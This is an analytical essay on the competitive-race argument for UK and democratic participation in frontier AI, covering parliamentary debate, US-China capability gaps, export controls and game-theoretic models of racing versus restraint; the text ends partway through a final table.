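# Should the UK or Any Democracy Opt Out of Frontier AI While Its Rivals Invest? The Competitive-Race Argument and Its Critics

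## What is the argument, and what would opting out mean?

The race argument is that a country must take part in developing the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because rivals with other values will develop it anyway. The House of Lords Library broadly defines AI as the ability of computer systems to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. In the United States, the argument is usually about China. In Britain, ministers who rank the UK third in AI, behind the United States and China, use the argument to explain why the country should neither pause nor stand aside. Critics answer that a race is a poor way to build technology its developers may be unable to control, and that governments help to start a race by talking about one.

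Liz Kendall (2026), in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, rejected calls to pause AI as a "double betrayal" of British talent and British interests. Kendall, then Technology Secretary, gave the speech on 28 April at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. She argued that nations pull ahead when they master the "defining currency" of their age, which used to be navies, railways and power grids and is now AI. Rival countries that glimpse a new technology rush to build it first, she said, so a country that retreats leaves AI for others to exploit to its disadvantage. She concluded that nobody can choose whether the world has AI, only whether to shape it by their own interests and values or live "at its mercy and whim".

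Her predecessor, Peter Kyle (2025), had already said in *Peter Kyle's Mansion House Speech 2025*, delivered that September, that whether to adopt AI was the wrong question, because AI "is going to happen" in every country from Britain to North Korea. He also argued that without an AI industry on its own soil, Britain would always be "beholden to others" and would have to buy off the shelf from overseas, which he would not accept for military technology, the health service or data protection. The first point is about using AI and the second is about building it, and a worry about dependence connects them. He discusses hostile powers mainly in a story about Soviet engineers who copied an American microchip and fell behind.

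William Hague, a former Foreign Secretary, had earlier made the geopolitical argument more bluntly in his foreword to the Council on Geostrategy's *AI power and British strategy*. He wrote that the UK and the West had to lead in AI so that autocracies such as China would gain no significant advantage in such a critical area. He also conceded that Britain could not match the public money of the United States, China or the Gulf states.

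### The Lords debate of January 2026

Supporters and opponents of a halt held a short debate in the House of Lords on 29 January 2026, according to the official record republished by Parallel Parliament (2026). Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. He said that companies had made superintelligence their explicit goal, that each felt compelled to go faster because the others did, and that armed forces had a strong motive to follow. But he saw room for a treaty because no nation, including the United States and China, had an interest in losing control of its own weapons or infrastructure. He cited the nuclear reductions agreed during the Cold War and the Chemical Weapons Convention of the 1990s. He also reported that Demis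 Hassabis, the head of the AI company Google DeepMind, had said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit.

Lord Markham, a Conservative, accepted that the danger was real and said that serious people put the risk at around 10%. But he objected that restraint works only if the whole world joins in. North Korea acquired nuclear weapons even though they require huge, visible installations, and he thought superintelligence would take fewer resources and be much easier to hide. Since whoever built it first would probably take everything, he worried about Western developers, but less than about North Korea or al-Qaeda building it first while a "one-sided moratorium" held the West back.

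Speaking for the government, Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that Britain's ambition to lead the world in developing and deploying AI was "the way that will keep us safest of all". She argued that resilience and strategic advantage depended on being competitive, and that it mattered who built the models. She also praised the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, and listed the international forums in which Britain works on AI. She did not directly answer the call for a moratorium. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, interpreted her case for leadership as the government's reason for dismissing the idea.

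Hunt asked about an international moratorium, and Markham addresses that only in the part of the speech about hiding places. If cheats can build superintelligence undetected, a treaty would achieve little. The image of tied hands applies to a different proposal, in which Britain or the West stops alone. Lloyd's reply has a similar gap, because a government can try both to lead in AI and to negotiate limits on it at the same time.

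### Frontier AI and superintelligence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and plan an experiment, whereas older systems each did one job. A model stops counting as frontier AI when better ones appear. Legislators who want a firmer test tend to count the computation used to train a model. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a September 2026 bill in the US House of Representatives that sets the threshold for "advanced" AI at 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations and has an official adjust it every year.

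Sarah Edwards MP described the race as a global competition to build and control the most advanced AI systems when she chaired an April 2026 session for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Ministers sometimes use the word for something else. In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, given on 28 January 2026, the day before the Lords debate, Kendall (2026) promised to keep Britain's foot on the accelerator because other countries were doing the same. She then said that Britain should not try to outrun the United States or China on building data centres, and should focus on winning the race to adopt AI. A country can win that race with models it bought from someone else.

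Superintelligence is harder to define. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, described to the Lords a scale from a Google DeepMind paper that runs from level 1, the ability of an unskilled person, to level 5, where a system outperforms all humans. The scale also separates narrow systems from general ones. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, already outperforms all humans at that one task, so narrow superintelligence exists on this scale, and the dispute is over general superintelligence. Tarassenko judged that general AI was still at level 1 that January, and he noted that experts disagreed widely about how far off level 5 was.

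Lawmakers tend to test for danger as well as ability. The American bill covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The test in a British bill of the same month is serious damage to national security, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. These definitions could cover different systems. For example, a system that has poor general knowledge but is very good at designing pathogens might meet a test of danger but not a test of ability.

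British ministers have changed their language quickly. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, now the minister for AI, said in a written answer that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In January 2026 Lloyd told the Lords that people still debated what superintelligence meant and whether anyone could achieve it (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). By October 2026 Narayan was speaking of crossing "the threshold into the age of superintelligence" (LBC, *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines*).

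### Five premises

Speeches leave steps out. With the steps put back, the race argument runs as follows.

1. Rivals will go on developing frontier AI whatever the country does.
2. Leading in frontier AI brings power over others.
3. It matters whose values the leader holds.
4. The country's taking part changes the outcome.
5. The danger that its taking part adds is smaller than the gain.

The conclusion is that the country should take part. It depends on all five premises, and none of the speeches above defends all of them.

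The claim that rivals will go on regardless is about what they would do if the country stopped. Figures for Chinese or American investment show what those countries are doing now, but not how either would respond if another country halted or proposed a mutual halt. If rivals would also stop, or slow down considerably, the country would lose little by abstaining and might make everyone safer.

Even if rivals would not stop, a country could let them win if winning brought only prestige, so the argument also depends on AI bringing power. Speakers differ on how much. Kyle expected the countries that use AI well to become the economic superpowers of the future, and Kendall told RUSI that they would also build far more powerful militaries. Markham went furthest, claiming that the winner takes all. The specialist literature calls this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological lead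 large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A larger advantage would make abstaining worse, but it is also harder to show that AI would provide one.

Power and persistent rivals give every state, democratic or not, the same reason to race. A North Korean official could agree with most of Kyle's speech. The case for democracies in particular depends on a further claim, that the world would be worse off with an autocracy in the lead than with a democracy. Kendall's phrase "interests and values" blurs this point, because national interest alone would justify Britain in racing against France, which is also a democracy.

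The fourth premise concerns the country's marginal effect, the difference its participation makes. China might be determined to lead, and a Chinese lead might be dangerous, but British participation might still not change the result. Hague wrote that "we and the West" must lead, but the West could lead without Britain. This premise is also in some tension with the first. The first holds that rivals are so large and determined that nothing the country does will divert them, while the fourth requires the country to have enough weight to change who comes out ahead. A state that accounts for a large share of frontier AI can claim both without much difficulty. For a middle power, a state with real influence but far fewer resources than the United States or China, the reasons that make the first premise plausible count against the fourth.

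Finally, another participant may add to the danger by leaving less time for safety work, giving thieves another set of models to steal, or building a system that escapes its makers' control. Markham compared two fears and said which was worse, but the argument depends on a narrower comparison, between the danger that the country's participation adds and the danger that it removes.

A little notation helps. Let *p₀* be the chance that a hostile rival comes to dominate if the country abstains, and *p₁* the same chance if it takes part. Let *r₀* and *r₁* be the chances of a catastrophe from AI itself in those two cases, *L* the harm from hostile domination and *C* the harm from the catastrophe. Leaving ordinary economic benefits aside, taking part is the better choice only if

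(*p₀* − *p₁*) × *L* > (*r₁* − *r₀*) × *C*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that taking part lowers the chance of hostile domination from 20% to 19% and raises the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 10.5%. The country should take part only if hostile domination would be more than half as bad as the catastrophe. The first premise implies that *p₀* is high, the premises about power and values imply that *L* is large, and the premise about marginal effect implies that the gap between *p₀* and *p₁* is big enough to matter. Showing that *L* is enormous doesn't establish any of the four probabilities, which account for most of the disagreement.

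### Five meanings of opting out

"Opting out" and "pausing" each cover several policies. Five of them come up in the British debate, sometimes within one speech.

| Meaning | What the country gives up | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Not using AI | AI in hospitals, offices and the armed forces | Live alongside countries that use it |
| Not building frontier models at home | Training its own most capable models | Use foreign models, build narrower ones, test and regulate |
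| A domestic ban on superintelligence only | Work that would create superintelligence | Build and use everything below the legal line |
| A unilateral pause | New advanced models for a period, whatever others do | Use existing models and resume later |
| Seeking an international moratorium | Nothing until others agree | Build, use and negotiate |

Hardly anyone proposes giving up the use of AI. Hunt opened his speech by congratulating the government on a scheme to bring AI specialists into Whitehall, and told the House that he was no Luddite. Faster stroke treatment and more productive firms are good reasons to adopt AI, but they have no bearing on his proposed moratorium, which would leave those uses in place.

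Most democracies do not build frontier models, and few of them made a decision not to. The usual objection is that this leaves a country dependent on foreign suppliers, and the objection would hold even if every supplier were friendly. Kyle's fear of buying off the shelf applies to an American product as much as to a Chinese one. This is the case for sovereign AI, meaning AI capability that a state controls or can rely on without another state's consent, and a person can accept it while rejecting the race argument. The phrase "at home" is also imprecise, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American owner.

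*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the government in September 2026 to support a ban on superintelligence alone. Such a ban would leave today's industry largely unaffected if the legal threshold were high enough. The general importance of AI is therefore not enough reason to oppose it on race grounds. Opponents have to argue that Britain needs superintelligence in particular, or that the threshold would cover too much other AI.

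The race argument applies fully to a unilateral pause, because the country stops while its rivals continue. The American bill contains both a pause and a separate ban on superintelligence. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (adjust with further training) a model above the computing threshold, and developers could not deploy unreleased models. The pause would end once a new federal department was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place. According to The Standard, critics of stricter controls warn that slower American development could weaken competitiveness. That objection applies to both measures, but for different lengths of time.

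A country that seeks an international moratorium practises conditional restraint: it offers to hold back, but only if others verifiably do the same. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee asked the Lords for this, with verifiable commitments from every major AI-developing nation. The peers who doubted her questioned whether a moratorium was feasible, rather than arguing that Britain would fall behind. In Parallel Parliament's record, Tarassenko calls a moratorium unenforceable, and Baroness Neville-Jones calls it highly desirable but out of reach in the short term while Donald Trump is President. Their objections require a stronger first premise than the race argument usually has, that rivals would refuse any agreement or cheat on it. Even if that were true, the harm from asking would be mostly diplomatic.

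Kendall's contrast between a world with AI and a world without it applies to some of these policies but not others. It is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a country could make AI go away by declining to use it. It also counts against a British pause justified as a way of halting AI everywhere, and her complaint that a pause would signal that "Britain is closed" makes sense only if Britain pauses alone. The contrast is less decisive on whether to build models at home. A country without its own frontier models still lives in a world with AI, but it can shape AI through its laws, purchases and testing, which Kendall herself counted among Britain's strengths. The contrast does not apply to an international moratorium on superintelligence. Hunt wanted a world with AI but without superintelligence, and the inevitability of existing technology does not show that such a world is impossible. A domestic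 ban on superintelligence falls in between, because it would keep superintelligence out of British laboratories but would not by itself stop anyone else from building it.

The government has since moved towards negotiation while still promising to build AI. In September 2026 Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that Britain should develop, deploy and benefit from the most advanced AI rather than watch the revolution happen elsewhere. On 30 November Andy Burnham, who had become Prime Minister that summer, warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems could build their successors without human control. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his plan to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human control, disclosure of risks and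 independent checks. The compact would fall well short of a moratorium and would still need the agreement of governments that are racing. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports it alongside Trump's dismissal of international guardrails and his aim of beating China.

Two days later an interviewer asked Narayan about human extinction. LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction* reports that he said he was "incredibly worried", but that in the long term a country reduces the risk only "if you build this stuff here, shaped by our values". His worry gives more weight to the danger in the fifth premise. His remedy relies on the fourth premise, but he did not explain how a model built in Britain would make an American or Chinese one safer.

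## Are rivals really racing, and how close are they?

The race argument starts from the premise that rivals will keep developing frontier AI whatever the country does. Most of its supporters have China in mind, and by "race" they may mean that China is investing heavily in AI, that it wants to lead in AI, or that it is trying to build superintelligence before anyone else. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because a government can fund data centres to make its factories more productive, and can hope to lead the world in robots and cheap models without aiming at superintelligence.

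Sam Roggeveen objects in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* that the word "race" also implies a finish line, a winner and a loser. He quotes Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, who thinks China is "behind the US, but not by years" and prefers to speak of winning the AI future. Wang means spreading AI through society as well as building good models.

### Spending and computing power

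*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) compares the two countries' money. On computing power, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a production figure.

| What the figure counts | United States to China | Source |
|---|---|---|
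| Capital spending by the largest cloud and internet companies, projected for 2026 | $764bn to $102bn (7.5 to 1) | Heffernan, from Goldman Sachs |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9bn to $12.4bn (23 to 1) | Heffernan |
| Computing power that the top laboratories can use, including what Chinese ones rent abroad | 16 to 1 | ChinaTalk, from IFP |
| AI computing power that each country makes | 50 to 1 | 80,000 Hours |

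The capital spending figures cover the American companies Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. They include buildings, servers and chips anywhere in the world, but not researchers' salaries. Some of the equipment will run ordinary cloud services. Both totals are growing by roughly 80% a year, so the ratio between them is barely changing.

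Comparing only private investment overstates the American lead, because the Chinese state funds some of what private investors fund in the United States. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that the Chinese government would supply up to 400 billion yuan, about $56 billion, of that year's capital spending on AI. Government capital spending and private investment aren't directly comparable, but adding the full amount to Chinese private investment still gives only about a quarter of American private investment.

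Chips are a better guide to what a laboratory can train. Chinese laboratories have access to more chips than China produces because they also buy, smuggle and rent American ones. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027.

### How far behind are the Chinese models?

Newspapers tend to give the US-China gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% for June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3%.

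Such percentages can mislead. Stanford University's AI Index found a gap of 2.7% in March 2026 on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. According to Heffernan, the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model 1,464. These are ratings like those of chess players, and their zero point is arbitrary, so it means little to express 39 points as a share of the total. The usual formula for such ratings turns the difference into an expected share of the votes:

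1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.

People would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100. That is close to a tie on the questions people ask on a website, but it is weak evidence of how the models compare on harder work.

Researchers more often measure the gap in months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it used the index to compare closed models with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the most recent date on which the world's best model had not been significantly better than that day's best open model. The average lag was four months. This criterion is generous, because the open model needs to win in only 5% of statistical resamplings to count as having caught up. When Epoch required the open model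 to have the higher central score, the lag grew to six months.

Epoch compared open models with closed ones, which is only roughly the same as comparing China with the United States. The leading open models that spring were Chinese. Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 151.6, against 159.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. But the method misses any Chinese model that its developer keeps closed, as Alibaba has since done with Qwen 4. Epoch has also compared the two countries directly and, according to ChinaTalk, found that China lags by about seven months on average.

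The real gap may be larger. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often hold back their strongest models for months, so ChinaTalk adds two months to its estimate of the gap. Developers can also tune models to do well on public tests, and *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that these tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Private tests might overstate the gap, according to the same analysis, because testers who want to keep their questions secret may run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which can make the models perform worse.

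AISI has measured the gap in hacking ability, which bears more directly on national power than a general score does. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the best closed models. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. On simulated networks, where a model must plan and carry out a long attack by itself, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI has fewer of these networks and gives the result less weight. It also warned against assuming that open models would soon repeat the large jump that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

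Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, says that K3 practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. Businessweek asked seven models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop. K3 did it for $11.91 and Claude Fable 5 for $48.99. Most of the seven produced a site that worked perfectly, so the test is good evidence about price but was too easy to show which model was more capable.

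AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave K3 a harder test. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the two strongest American models finished it six and seven times. The institutes also tested whether models could exploit 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's code. K3 scored 32%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never became able to run code of its choice on the target, while the American models did on about 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes call these results preliminary, and they base their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on the browser test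 alone.

The lead seems to have grown since then. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking. By late November Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports these scores and suggests the lag could reach nine months. Part of the difference in scores arises because Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse. The gap in percentage terms went from 6% in June to 28% in November, but most estimates in months stayed between four and nine. A lag of six or seven months is the best-supported estimate, and it is more likely to be too low than too high.

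### What is China trying to build?

China has officially aimed to lead in AI since 2017, when a State Council plan set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025, which now guides ministries, is mostly about using AI. Its numerical targets are for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. This resembles the race to adopt AI that Kendall wanted Britain to win, and several countries can do well in it at once.

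Some Chinese companies aim higher. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the goal beyond AGI. There is no good reason to dismiss these statements, though such claims help companies recruit staff and attract investors in both China and California. Money is a larger obstacle, since the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

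The Chinese state has not behaved as if superintelligence were close and the first to build it would win everything. In January 2026 Washington approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's best chips, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off in order to protect its own chip industry. A government rushing to build superintelligence first would probably have taken the chips. The decision makes more sense if Beijing expects a long contest and fears depending on an American supplier. Most Chinese AI companies also let anyone download their best models, which helps a company that is behind win customers but would make little sense for one protecting a secret lead.

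Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and that it had to be safe, reliable and controllable. In the same speech he called for self-reliance and a strong emphasis on applications. In November 2024 he and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. A ruler who cares this much about control has good reason to fear a system that nobody can control. He might also want a very powerful system that obeys him, and his public remarks are compatible with both.

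Analysts disagree about what comes next. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the Chinese Communist Party would make an extraordinary effort to compete once it grasped what AGI meant. Wang, in the letter that the Lowy Institute quotes, doubts the idea behind such predictions, that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage. He sees Chinese laboratories as dogged followers that would probably reach superintelligence soon after American ones did. Aschenbrenner's prediction is a reason not to treat China's present priorities as permanent, but it depends on Beijing changing its mind, so it isn't evidence that China is racing to superintelligence today.

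The word "superintelligence" can also mislead readers, because VOA, a US government-funded broadcaster, now uses it for what other people call AI. The "flagship Chinese SI models" in the title of one of its December stories, for example, are the next language models from Zhipu and Moonshot.

### The United States is racing too

American policy is more explicit. An executive order of January 2025 committed the United States to sustaining and enhancing its "global AI dominance", and the White House named its AI plan that July "Winning the Race". David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, said the country was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". Before Trump returned to office, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

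El Financiero reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all supported some kind of slowdown after a series of incidents in which AI systems behaved in unpredictable and disturbing ways. Neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed willing to follow, although the two governments have since opened a dialogue on AI.

A Chinese official could therefore make the race argument at least as well as an American official, since China's main rival has more money, more chips, better models and a declared policy of winning. This complicates the argument for Britain, because the country most openly determined to keep developing frontier AI is its closest ally. American determination may strengthen the case for sovereign AI, but it doesn't support the argument that Britain must invest to keep autocracies from taking the lead.

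### Can anyone change a rival's pace?

American export controls are the best evidence on whether a rival's pace is fixed, because they are meant to change it. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked it from selling those machines to China since 2019. Since 2022 exporters have needed a licence to ship chips such as Nvidia's H100 to China, and since December 2024 American rules have banned sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips require. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could put Chinese-made memory into only about 16% of its AI chips this year, according to 80,000 Hours.

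Chinese companies found ways round the controls. They bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fell just under the legal limits. Smugglers relabelled banned chips with an invented brand name. Mostly, companies rented chips in other countries, which the rules allowed. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. But enforcement worked when governments tried it. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

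On 19 November 2026 the US moved to restrict Chinese companies' renting of computing power abroad. The new rule requires a licence for overseas data centres that supply them with more computing power than about 750 H100 chips provide. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times that relies on unnamed sources, Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. That could delay its next flagship model, Kimi K4, until the middle of 2027.

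The same report says that Zhipu's next flagship was already late, partly because American companies had made their models harder to copy. One way to copy a model is distillation, in which a developer puts huge numbers of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. In September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Moonshot says K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's design.

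IFP has estimated how much distillation matters. It calculates that having 16 times the computing power should put American laboratories about 13 months ahead, and that distillation wins back about half of that. A simple formula reproduces these figures. If *R* is the ratio of American to Chinese computing power, and each doubling of *R* adds the same amount to the lead, then

lead without distillation ≈ 13 × (log *R* / log 16) months.

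When *R* is 4, the lead is six and a half months, so distillation helps Chinese laboratories as much as having four times as many chips would. The formula also suggests that slowing down would reduce the leader's advantage by less than people expect. If American laboratories gave up half their computing power, *R* would fall from 16 to 8, and the lead without distillation would fall from 13 months to a little under 10.

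ChinaTalk applies this reasoning to what China would do if the United States slowed down. It argues that Chinese laboratories benefit from following American ones. They copy the answers of American models, adopt methods that American companies have already tested, and buy training data that has become cheap. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to copy it, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. If this is right, China's pace depends partly on America's, and the United States could slow down somewhat without waiting for an agreement.

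The estimate is uncertain because IFP had little data on how much distillation helps, and other estimates vary a good deal. Chinese laboratories may be closest in writing software, where they can learn from an American model's visible actions even when its maker hides its reasoning. AI research is mostly software work, so a laboratory that became good enough at software might no longer need to learn from American models. Controls also give China a reason to become independent. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that he expected the gap to widen in the near term, but that the move to Chinese chips could leave the industry less exposed to foreign restrictions later. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese chips can sustain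 long training runs.

Controls can therefore slow a rival, but we learn little from them about what it wants. China has kept building under pressure, as the race argument predicts. But nobody has yet offered Beijing a halt that both sides could verify, and its response to pressure is poor evidence of how it would respond to such an offer.

### What is left of the premise

China invests heavily in AI, and nothing suggests that it would stop if another country did. But American companies spend several times as much and supply many of the chips that Chinese companies use, so China's investment doesn't show that it is about to overtake the United States.

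The claim that China wants to lead in AI also holds, if leading includes adoption, chips and robots. China will very probably continue whatever other countries do, but their choices will affect its speed. The United States can speed China up by selling it chips and publishing models, or slow it down by withholding them. Americans who say that slowing down is pointless because China will carry on anyway overlook how much of China's progress starts in America.

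The claim that China is trying to build superintelligence first is unproven. Executives at some Chinese companies have said they want to build it, but the government has put chip independence and everyday uses of AI ahead of speed. A race argument that relies on this claim needs evidence that the government has changed its priorities, or a good reason to expect that it will.

The premise that China would continue regardless is stronger if Britain stops building frontier models than if the United States does. Chinese laboratories depend on American models and chips, which a British withdrawal would barely affect, so China would carry on much as before. Britain and its neighbours might have more influence as suppliers of computing power, since Moonshot has been trying to rent more of it in Europe.

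## When does holding back leave a country worse off?

If rivals will keep building frontier AI whatever anyone else does, a country that stops gives up its own chance of leading and gains little safety, because the harm from an out-of-control American or Chinese system would not stop at a border. This reasoning underlies both "if we stop, they will not" and Lord Markham's worry about a one-sided moratorium. The conclusion depends on how much the country's own work would add to the danger. It also depends on what the country would want to do if its rivals did stop, which the slogan leaves out.

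Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes both points easier to examine.

### Two games

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues against racing but begins with a table that represents its opponents' view. Two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. The first number in each cell is the country's payoff and the second is its rival's. Higher is better, though the numbers mainly show the order of preference.

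| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Country races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, the country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the country gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the rival's payoffs are the same, so both race and get 2. Both would prefer to hold back together and get 3 each.

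In this game it makes no difference whether the rival would stop. A country with these preferences would race even if it knew that the rival was about to give up, since racing alone is its best outcome. A minister who says "we must go on because they will" is therefore describing some other set of preferences, in which the country would hold back if its rivals did. Demis Hassabis's reported willingness to support a pause that everyone joined suggests the same preferences. They fit the table that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum end with:

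| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Country races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. A country now does best by holding back if its rival holds back (5 against 3), but still does best by racing if its rival races (1 against 0). Two countries that trust each other can therefore both hold back, while two that expect the worst will both race, and in either case neither gains by changing course alone.

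Whether a country should hold back depends on how likely its rival is to do the same. If the numbers are taken at face value and *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 5*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so the country should hold back if *p* is above one third. If its government feared falling behind so much that being left behind were worth −5 instead of 0, the game would still be a stag hunt, but the country would need to be more than 75% sure that its rival would hold back.

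The race argument can therefore succeed in a stag hunt only if the country has good reason to expect its rival to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They think no country is ever in that position, partly because one side's restraint makes the other less likely to race. This last point applies more to the United States than to Britain, whose withdrawal would barely affect Chinese laboratories.

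### Which beliefs change the game?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's first table sets the payoff at 2 when both countries race. They later lower it to 1 because speed makes AI more dangerous. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it, and legislatures and diplomats cannot double their pace to match. Some dangers, such as misuse by whoever controls the system or a war to stop a rival's project, would remain even if engineers learned to make AI do exactly what they intended.

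They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain the dominance it hopes for. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because countries that both hold back can cooperate on safety and are less likely to fight.

The extra danger when both countries race does not by itself change the game. If mutual racing has a payoff of 1, a country still does better by racing when its rival races, and it still gets 4 if it races alone. Warning that an AI race is dangerous is therefore not enough to answer someone who thinks it is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side in a prisoner's dilemma already knows that the race is bad for both.

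The prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt if a country believes that racing *alone* is dangerous enough. Suppose the 4 and the 3 in the first table did measure value, that a catastrophe was worth 0, and that a country racing alone had a chance *d* of causing one. Racing alone would then be worth 4 × (1 − *d*). Once *d* is above 25%, this is less than 3, so the country would rather hold back with its rival than race alone.

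Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks that a country well ahead of its rivals would face much less danger, because it could give up part of its lead to get safety right. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that this plan needs China to stand by while the United States extends its lead, and an American government that would use that lead to improve safety. They see little sign of such concern for safety in the Trump administration. Because their objection is to the leader's likely conduct, it leaves open whether a more careful leader could use the time well. Aschenbrenner is surely right that having the time is better than not having it.

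Another belief matters when the rival is already racing. In both tables a country would rather be in a two-sided race than be left behind. But a two-sided race might be so likely to end in human extinction that losing would be preferable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this possibility in a footnote and leave it out of their tables. With it included, there are four games:

| A country's outcomes, from best to worst | Game | Best choice |
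|---|---|---|
| Race alone; both hold back; both race; hold back alone | Prisoner's dilemma | Race |
| Both hold back; race alone; both race; hold back alone | Stag hunt | Do as the rival does |
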